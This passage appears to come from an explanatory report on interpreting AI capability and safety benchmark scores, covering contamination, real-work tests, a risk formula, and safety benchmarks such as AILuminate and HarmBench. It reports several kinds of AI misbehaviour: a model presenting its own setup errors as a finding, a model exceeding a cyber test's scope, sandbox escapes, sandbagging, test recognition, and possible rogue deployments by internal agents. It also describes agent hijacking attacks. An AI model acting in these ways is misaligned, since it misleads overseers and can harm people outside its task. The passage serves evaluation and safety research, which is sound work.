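Benchmark makers also tend to neglect statistics. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety. Suppose one model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 58. If the questions are a random sample of the subject, the 95% margin of error on that four-point lead is about 14 points either way, so the lead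 could easily be luck, but a reader who sees only the two scores may not realize this.

Small leads are especially hard to interpret on old, easy tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

### Training on test material

A model may score well on a public benchmark partly from memory if the tasks were in its training data. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, much as a school can drill its pupils on past papers. Either way, the score will overstate how well the model does on work it hasn't seen.

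Comparing results on public and unpublished tests is one way to look for this. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, includes the same two software tests as its DeepSeek evaluation, the public SWE-bench Verified and the unpublished PortBench. GLM-5.2 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on both, but by more on PortBench. The table shows these results alongside those for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, with odds ratios calculated here from the overall scores.

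| Models compared | Benchmark | Tasks public? | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 87.1% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | PortBench | No | 60.7% | 41.7% | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | PortBench | No | 78% | 44% | 34 | 4.5 |

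We would expect the wider gap on PortBench if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench tasks or close copies of them, but the gap does not prove that Z.ai did so. As with DeepSeek, the model may instead be worse at rewriting programs, which PortBench requires, than at fixing reported problems in existing software, which SWE-bench requires.

PortBench is also harder for both models, and the same difference in ability produces a larger gap in percentage points when scores are nearer 50%. The odds ratio roughly corrects for this. For GLM-5.2, the ratio is about the same on both tests, so difficulty alone could explain the wider gap. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ratio is three times as high on PortBench, so difficulty is a much less likely explanation, but weakness at rewriting programs could still explain the gap.

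Comparing two models also can't reveal a problem they share. If both developers had trained on SWE-bench tasks to the same extent, the gap between the models might look normal while both scores were too high. The buyer would then choose the better model, but it would perform worse on the buyer's work than its score suggested.

A more direct check is to give a model an old task and a new one of the same kind. Epoch AI's researchers did this with the video game Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel. The original is nearly ten years old, and the models have a lot of prior knowledge about it. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Mantell and Stewart take the results as a sign that the top models weren't relying solely on prior knowledge. The benefits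 office can do something similar by testing a model on letters that arrived after the model's release.

### From a type of task to the buyer's own work

Some recent benchmarks use tasks from paid work, which brings them closer to what a buyer needs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job. The letters a caseworker deals with are often less clear and less complete. A resident may leave out a date, or mention in passing a change of address that affects a different benefit.

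A benchmark's choice of occupations matters too. One of the three benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index, measures how often an agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by human evaluators. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is rapid progress, but the projects are in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, and its makers deliberately left out government.

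The people a system serves can also differ from those in the test. In one study that Caban describes, agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The study also found consistently lower success rates for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A city whose residents write in many varieties of English can't assume a published success rate applies to all of them.

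### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's employees do research, design and programming, so it could check whether a high score on its index predicts good performance on that work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from that work. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index.

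The organisation had described its method in October, in an earlier round that tested six models on 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

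Staff then graded the results by hand. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the score is the share of items a model met on the checklist Epoch AI would use for an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean the organisation could hand the task over to the model. A model that scores 65% has still failed the task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back for revision. It also hasn't necessarily done 65% of the job, since the items it met may have been the easy ones.

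Some of the October mistakes would be hard to spot in a finished report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much, while a human designer made a simple one. The leading models generally did well at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and badly at work that needed judgment.

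The November round found similar weaknesses. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a buyer has good reason not to let a model grade its own trial. The best result was in data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee.

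In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both averaged 65% on the work tasks, with slightly different index values of 166 and 169. In the next round, two models that nearly tied on the index were 17 points apart on the work tasks. The index would not have helped a buyer choose between the two leading models in either round.

However, the study is small. If one result out of 11 drops from 90% to 30%, the average falls by more than 5 points, and with only one attempt at each task, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects chance or a real weakness. The grading also reflects the standards of one demanding research organisation. Still, Epoch AI had no obvious reason to make its own index look less useful, and hand grading by people who do the work is about the best evidence a buyer could get.

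*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, so it would be wrong to conclude that Fable 5.2 is the better model for work in general. These results also depend on the scoring rules. Safety filters sometimes stop both models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and legal and financial tasks earn nothing unless the answer is fully correct. The paper therefore includes a second ranking that excludes the three filtered fields and gives partial credit. OpenAI leads both rankings, and Kan and colleagues think either could be called the correct one.

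In the benefits office's own scoring, partial credit makes sense if a caseworker corrects every draft, because a letter that meets 82% of the requirements may then save more time than one that meets 65%. If the letters go out unchecked, both products fail. The case for partial credit also depends on the caseworker noticing what is wrong. According to The Decoder's article on AA-Briefcase, stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. A busy caseworker could easily miss the same details.

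### Average success and dependability

Most benchmark scores are averages, but a buyer often needs a system that works every time. If a system succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To have a 90% chance of five successes in a row, it would need to succeed in about 98% of attempts.

Errors add up when a piece of work has several parts. A letter from the benefits office may have to identify the right case, apply the right rule, calculate the payment, state the deadline and list the documents the resident must send. If a model gets each of these five parts right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 59% of its letters will be fully correct.

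Errors in practice are rarely independent. A model might always succeed with nine of ten equally common types of letter and always fail with the tenth. Its average would also be 90%, but if the office ran every letter five times, 90% of the letters would come out right all five times. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with anywhere from 59% to 90% of letters coming out right all five times. The model with predictable failures is much easier to manage, because the office can send the tenth type of letter straight to a caseworker. The office can only find out which sort of model it has by running the same letters repeatedly.

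Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is good enough for charts that a colleague will check before publication, but not for changing residents' bank details.

An average also treats all failures alike, although some do far more damage than others. AutomationBench-AA therefore gives zero for any task in which the model does something forbidden. Suppose model A completes 85 tasks out of 100 but alters a record it should have left alone in 15 of those 85, while model B completes 75 and does no damage. A leads 85 to 75 if only completion counts, but B leads 75 to 70 under the zero rule.

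The zero rule suits a product that can change case files, but it doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. Model B might leave the other 25 tasks unfinished, while a third model might complete 75 cleanly and delete a file in each of the other 25. Both would score 75, although the third model would damage a benefits office's records. A buyer should ask the vendor how often the system took a forbidden action, separately from how often it failed.

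### Why an index is still a fair first filter

A capability index can still be useful, and the finding that benchmark labels mean little supports using one. If models rank in much the same order on knowledge tests as on reasoning tests, a model that does well on an index will probably do fairly well on related tests that the index leaves out. An average over several benchmarks is also less sensitive to the faults of any one of them.

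Serious errors in a benchmark don't always change the rankings much. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that after Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in its advanced mathematics benchmark, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

The tests on real work support the same conclusion. In Epoch AI's October round, the leading closed models did best, and open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Epoch AI's index and GDPx give conflicting results on the small differences between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, but both rank these two models at the top.

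Agreement between rankings is much better evidence about large differences than small ones. Desai and colleagues measured it with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. If two rankings of 53 models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is still 0.9999. The open models in the study also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and models that differ so much in size are relatively easy to rank. Choosing from a shortlist of three leading models is harder, and a high correlation across all 53 gives a buyer little help with it.

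Price is also a good reason to keep a cheaper model on the shortlist. According to The Decoder, a single AA-Briefcase task cost from about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 with Claude Fable 5. Price differences that large make it worth giving a cheap model and an expensive one the same fifty letters, several times each, and having caseworkers grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

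## What a capability score says about danger

A product that drafts good letters can still do harm, and its drafting score says little about how likely that is. Three things have to happen first. Someone has to try to use the model for something harmful, or the model has to be disposed to do it unprompted. The safeguards have to fail, whether they are refusals trained into the model, filters around it or limits on who gets access. And the model has to be able to carry out the task. The chances multiply:

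chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the model succeeds

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A capability score is evidence only about the chance that the model succeeds.

### A worked example

A less capable model can be more dangerous than a more capable one if its safeguards are weaker. Suppose model A can do a harmful task 60% of the time when nothing stops it, and its safeguards let 2% of requests through. Model B can do the task only 25% of the time, but its safeguards let 40% of requests through. The chance of harm per request is 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2%, for model A and 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%, for model B, which makes model B about eight times as hazardous.

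That ratio depends on how persistent the user is and whether the safeguards stay in place:

| Situation | Model A | Model B | More hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 1.2% | 10% | B, about 8 times |
| At least one success in 50 requests | 45% | 99.5% | B, about 2 times |
| One request, with the safeguards removed | 60% | 25% | A, about 2 times |

The middle row treats the 50 requests as independent. This is generous to the attacker, because a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again, and the provider may close the account.

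The example assumes that someone has already made a harmful request, so it leaves out how likely an attempt is. If model A is popular enough to receive more than eight times as many harmful requests as model B, it will do more harm in total. The example also treats every success as equally bad. If model A's successes did ten times as much damage as model B's, model A would do slightly more expected damage per request.

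Anthropic sells two products that come close to this example. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Fable's filters make harmful requests less likely to get through, and the vetting for Mythos makes such requests less likely in the first place. A capability score for the underlying model would be the same for both products.

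The same breakdown applies to harm that no user asks for. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering their capabilities, their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue what their developers intend) and how they were monitored. METR found it plausible that AI agents inside these companies had the means and motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without anyone knowing. A capability test could have provided evidence about the means but not about the motive.

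### GLM-5.2: four results for one model

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, is unusually useful because it reports capabilities and protections separately. The capability results cover overall capability and cyber capability, which is skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The protection results cover agent security and safeguards. Agent security is how well an agent resists hijacking, in which an outsider diverts it from its user's task. The safeguards result measures how often the model helps with requests it should refuse.

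| Result | GLM-5.2 | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Probably the best | Behind the leaders |
| Cyber capability | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Probably the best | Well behind the leaders |
| Agent security | No successful hijackings by publicly known attacks | Probably more robust | Less robust against tailored attacks |
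| Safeguards | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the exploit-development tasks | Answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models | Answered many more sensitive biology questions |

Across the results, GLM-5.2 tends to lead the open-weight models and trail the closed American ones, but the gaps between models vary a great deal. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, which is effectively a tie. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied much more often than the US models did. A regulator who saw only the science scores would have no reason to treat the two models differently.

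In the biology test, CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, and a wrong answer would count against the model as much as an equally detailed correct one.

In the cyber tests, GLM-5.2 scored lowest of three models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. It scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Yet it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards, although it refused most of a separate set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user states a malicious purpose, which a competent criminal has no reason to do. Security teams also do this kind of work legitimately, so a model that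 refused every such task would be less useful to defenders.

Even the agent security result combines two findings. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each situation, and never hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models. The tailored attacks tested only one goal an attacker might have, so they provide fairly weak evidence. Of the four results, agent security matters most to the benefits office, because its product reads letters from strangers all day and doesn't need to develop exploits.

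### The version tested and the version sold

The US models in CAISI's capability tests differed somewhat from the products customers can buy. CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are the filters and other protections around a model. The refusals trained into the models stayed on. For the security and safeguard tests, CAISI left the US models' system-level safeguards on to match what the public gets.

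Testing with the filters off is a sensible way to measure the parts of the formula. The chance of success is supposed to apply once the safeguards have already failed, and a tester who left the filters on would confuse what the model can't do with what the filters block. But the resulting score doesn't describe the product with its filters on. A security company that bought GPT-5.5 because of its ExploitBench score might find that the filters block some of its work. A regulator who applied the same score to the public version would overstate the danger.

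CAISI used GLM-5.2 without extra filters in all its tests, because that is the version people get if they download the model and run it themselves. It did not test Z.ai's online service, which could behave differently.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its trained refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. If ExploitBench scores are read as rough chances of success, GLM-5.2 with its refusals completely removed would succeed in 21.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 would succeed in 38.1% of the attempts its safeguards let through. Opus 4.8 would then be more hazardous per attempt only if its safeguards let through more than 56% of requests (21.4 divided by 38.1). Capability is the main limit on harm from a model that anyone can modify, so its capability score deserves more weight in a risk assessment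 than the score of a well-guarded closed model.

### When inability is enough

A capability score can directly support a safety claim in one case. If a model cannot do a dangerous task even when skilled testers try hard to make it succeed, it cannot cause the harm that depends on that task. The chance of success is close to zero, so the product of the three chances is also close to zero, and nobody has to predict what criminals will want or how well the filters will work.

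*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways to make this argument. The cheapest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on, say, biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous. A more targeted method is to ask experts which step stops most would-be attackers, then test whether the model can get someone past it. The most realistic and most expensive method is to simulate a large part of the threat. In one design, novices attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous procedure, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

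A general capability index can help only with the least demanding of these, and only for models well below the frontier. But *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, warns that even a model with below-frontier scores on general tests may help with cyberattacks or weapons, because general scores often don't measure those abilities directly.

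The argument that a model is safe because it can't do certain tasks also holds only if those tasks are relevant. A model may fail at the step the experts chose and still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. Two models that each fail alone may succeed together if one is good at ideas and the other at details.

Testers also have to put enough effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with different software around it, which shows how badly a tester could underestimate a model. Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort a realistic attacker would put in. It also recommends keeping versions of the model with fewer refusals for testing, because a refusal can otherwise look like an inability.

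A low score suggests low danger only if neither the model nor its developer is sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming on the test. A developer might want to avoid the duties that come with a high score, and a model might behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

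Finally, the result has to stay true. Better prompts and tools often appear within months of a release, so a model that fails a test now may pass it later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests building in a margin or treating the result as valid only for a limited time. Retraining can also add abilities, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Even perfect test conditions leave some statistical doubt. If a model fails all 30 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

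### Why the argument is weakening

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities worked best when models failed most hard tasks. In late 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly by asking how far short of a dangerous level its abilities fell, along with those of models likely to follow in the next six months. It did not assess the model's alignment. METR considered whether AI could automate AI research, which could make development much faster and harder to control, and whether agents could survive and spread on their own. It had earlier judged that, without a dramatic break in the trend, incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to reach even the precursors of these dangers.

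By the following summer, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, METR has too few failures to estimate where the model's limit lies.

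In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion partly on past trends, some weaknesses it had noticed in the model's judgment, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

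METR's update of November 20 deals with part of the problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The models still do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

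These failures are evidence of inability, but the margin is shrinking. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the test-design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Open-ended work is also the hardest kind to measure, because people have to judge the results, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

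Longer tasks stay ahead of the models for only a limited time. Newsroom America reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every four months, while METR's original work found seven months. If METR built tasks four times as long as today's models can manage, the models would catch up in 8 months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate, because METR estimates a task's difficulty mainly by paying skilled people to do it.

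The time horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's measurements to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift an individual time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured time horizon of 10 hours could have a true one anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. This error hardly matters for plotting progress, but it could undermine an argument from inability, which depends on the time horizon being right.

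In November, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for capability. So the risk can be low even when a capability test no longer clearly places a model below the threshold, but the case for low risk then has to rest on other evidence.

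For chemical and biological weapons, developers have already had to move from arguing that a model is incapable to arguing that its safeguards are sufficient. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections in 2025. OpenAI, for example, could no longer rule out that its models would help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes both arguments for one model. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so safety depends on safeguards and controlled access. For new weapons, the company still relies on inability, because it judges "with some uncertainty" that the model cannot replace the rare experts required to develop them.

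### Higher stakes and better behaviour

None of this settles whether more capable models are more dangerous in general. One view is that greater ability makes more serious mistakes possible, because a model that can't break into a computer can't do so by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a UK government cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber filters were off, so the rate is weak evidence of how the ordinary product behaves. The incident does show how serious a mistake can be when a model has the skill to act on it. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing recent incidents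 in cybersecurity tests.

The opposite view is that better models follow instructions and rules more reliably. Some harm comes from misunderstanding, and a model that understands a rule's purpose is less likely to break it in an unusual case. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at finding software flaws than earlier versions such as Mythos 5, yet broke out of its closed test environment less often in controlled tests. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a model may behave well in a test partly because it suspects it is being tested.

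Both views can be right, because expected damage depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much damage it can do each time. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but can do twenty times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles. If it can do only five times as much damage, the expected damage halves. A capability score doesn't measure either quantity. Following instructions well also doesn't protect against a user who gives harmful instructions, unless the model's rules require it to refuse and the safeguards hold.

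For the benefits office, the more capable model may well be the safer choice. The office can limit the damage by giving the product no access to payment records and having a caseworker read each draft. Within those limits, a model that follows the rulebook more closely will probably do less harm. A regulator worried about weapons or large cyberattacks can't rely on such limits, because the same model is available to people who would use it without them.

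## What safety benchmark scores measure

A safety benchmark covers part of what a capability score leaves out, mainly how often a model gives a harmful answer when someone asks for one. In most of these benchmarks, test makers write prompts designed to draw out bad answers, a judge decides which answers are unacceptable, and a formula turns those decisions into a score. The choices made at each step can change the score.

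### From prompts to a grade

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons sets the grades on its safety benchmark. The test covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical, such as violent crimes and self-harm, and five are nonphysical, such as privacy and defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings.

Outside suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons divided into two sets, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other confidential for official grades. Some prompts are direct requests for something harmful, and others use a simple trick, such as a claim that the user is an AI safety researcher. None simulates an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

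Several language models then judge each answer against a written standard. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise use the same models to filter its product's answers and get a perfect grade. For legal, medical, financial and electoral advice, the models check whether the answer includes a disclaimer but not whether the advice is correct. A letter from the benefits office with the wrong appeal deadline could therefore pass if it included a disclaimer.

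The score S is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. Most grades depend on the ratio

S* = S(model) / S(reference)

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. If the reference were a 2% violation rate on the 12,000 official prompts, the grades would be as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 |
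|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A model's grade can fall even if its answers don't change. A model with violations on 1.6% of prompts would be graded Good against the current reference, but only Fair if better small models lowered the reference to 1%.

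MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable answers. The same bias affects the reference, which cancels some of the error, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a model's error band can still span more than one grade.

### HELM Safety: five benchmarks in one average

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines existing benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, launched it with results for 24 models on these five tests:

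| Benchmark | Size at launch | Content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Questions that invite a stereotyped answer | Multiple-choice accuracy |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Blunt requests for obviously harmful help | Two model judges |
| HarmBench | 321 prompts | Harmful requests of many kinds | Two model judges |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 prompts | Attempts by testers to provoke harmful replies | Two model judges |
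| XSTest | 450 prompts | Harmless requests that sound harmful, and harmful ones | Two model judges |

The overall score is the plain average of the five results, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests therefore count as much as the tens of thousands of questions in BBQ.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall safety score but often refused to grade other models' harmful answers. It graded only 73% of the most difficult set. Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, partly because they would grade such answers.

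Stanford CRFM's HELM project entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to its page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. *HELM Benchmark*, on systems-analysis.ru, reports that the centre plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards, so a buyer probably won't find the newest models there.

### The same answers, judged differently

A recent experiment shows how much a safety score depends on the scorer, meaning the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks of harmful answers whose categories all derive from AI companies' usage policies, including StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. They paired each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer, making 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt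 once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any disagreement between scorers came from the scorers alone.

On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer labelled 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four scorers labelled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's scorer, which has the strictest standard of evidence, requires specific harmful detail. Someone who saw only the 97% would judge these models very differently from someone who saw only the 12%.

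Changing the scorer typically affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was about 16 percentage points across scorers and 10 across prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

A harsh scorer has little effect on a ranking if it is equally harsh on every model. The researchers therefore compared rankings across scorers, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separated the models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, and Gemma 2 always ranked among the safest three. Rankings in the middle were much less stable, especially for models retrained for a specialist field, which vendors often sell. One finance model ranged over nine places depending on the combination.

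Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. If two benchmarks measure the same thing under "privacy", their privacy rankings of models should be similar, and more similar than one benchmark's rankings for privacy and for an unrelated harm. Only four of the ten categories passed this test, all narrowly. For fraud, the average correlation was 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. Results for hate and political campaigning were almost as poor. The benefits office, which holds residents' medical and financial details, would probably care most about privacy, where a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another.

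The 13 models are a small sample, and the researchers matched categories by label, so two "privacy" sections may contain quite different requests. But a buyer who compares vendors' privacy scores relies on the same labels.

### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

A single benchmark can mix several kinds of behaviour. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses HELM's results for 81 models to examine whether HELM Safety measures one trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

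On three of the four relevant tests, the models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, so these tests could hardly separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page also marks that test, one of the three, as saturated. That left HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%. After dropping two of its items, the researchers had 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text.

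They hid a fifth of the results and used item response theory to predict them from the rest. If HarmBench measured a single trait, one number per model should predict its passes and failures about as well as several numbers do, but one number did worse. The best one-trait version had a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the version with separate traits for the three kinds of request. Using separate traits raised the typical probability given to the actual result from about 72% to 77%.

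Copyright seems to be the main reason. A model can reproduce a song lyric only if it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with whether it would refuse to help with a crime. For example, two models could each pass 300 of the 398 items, a score of 75%. The first might pass all 100 copyright items but fail 98 of the other 298, while the second passes only 20 copyright items but fails just 18 of the others. The second would be the better choice for nearly everyone except copyright holders such as record companies.

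When the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios still helped, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). Without them, HarmBench would come considerably closer to measuring one tendency, though this evidence suggests it would still not measure that tendency alone.

Combining different kinds of request in one score can also create apparent differences between companies' models. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, 13 items still favoured one company's models. When the researchers matched models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. They caution that this matching could partly hide real differences. The audit relied on HELM's two model judges and counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks, so HarmBench's original scoring method might produce different results.

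### When a safety score tracks capability

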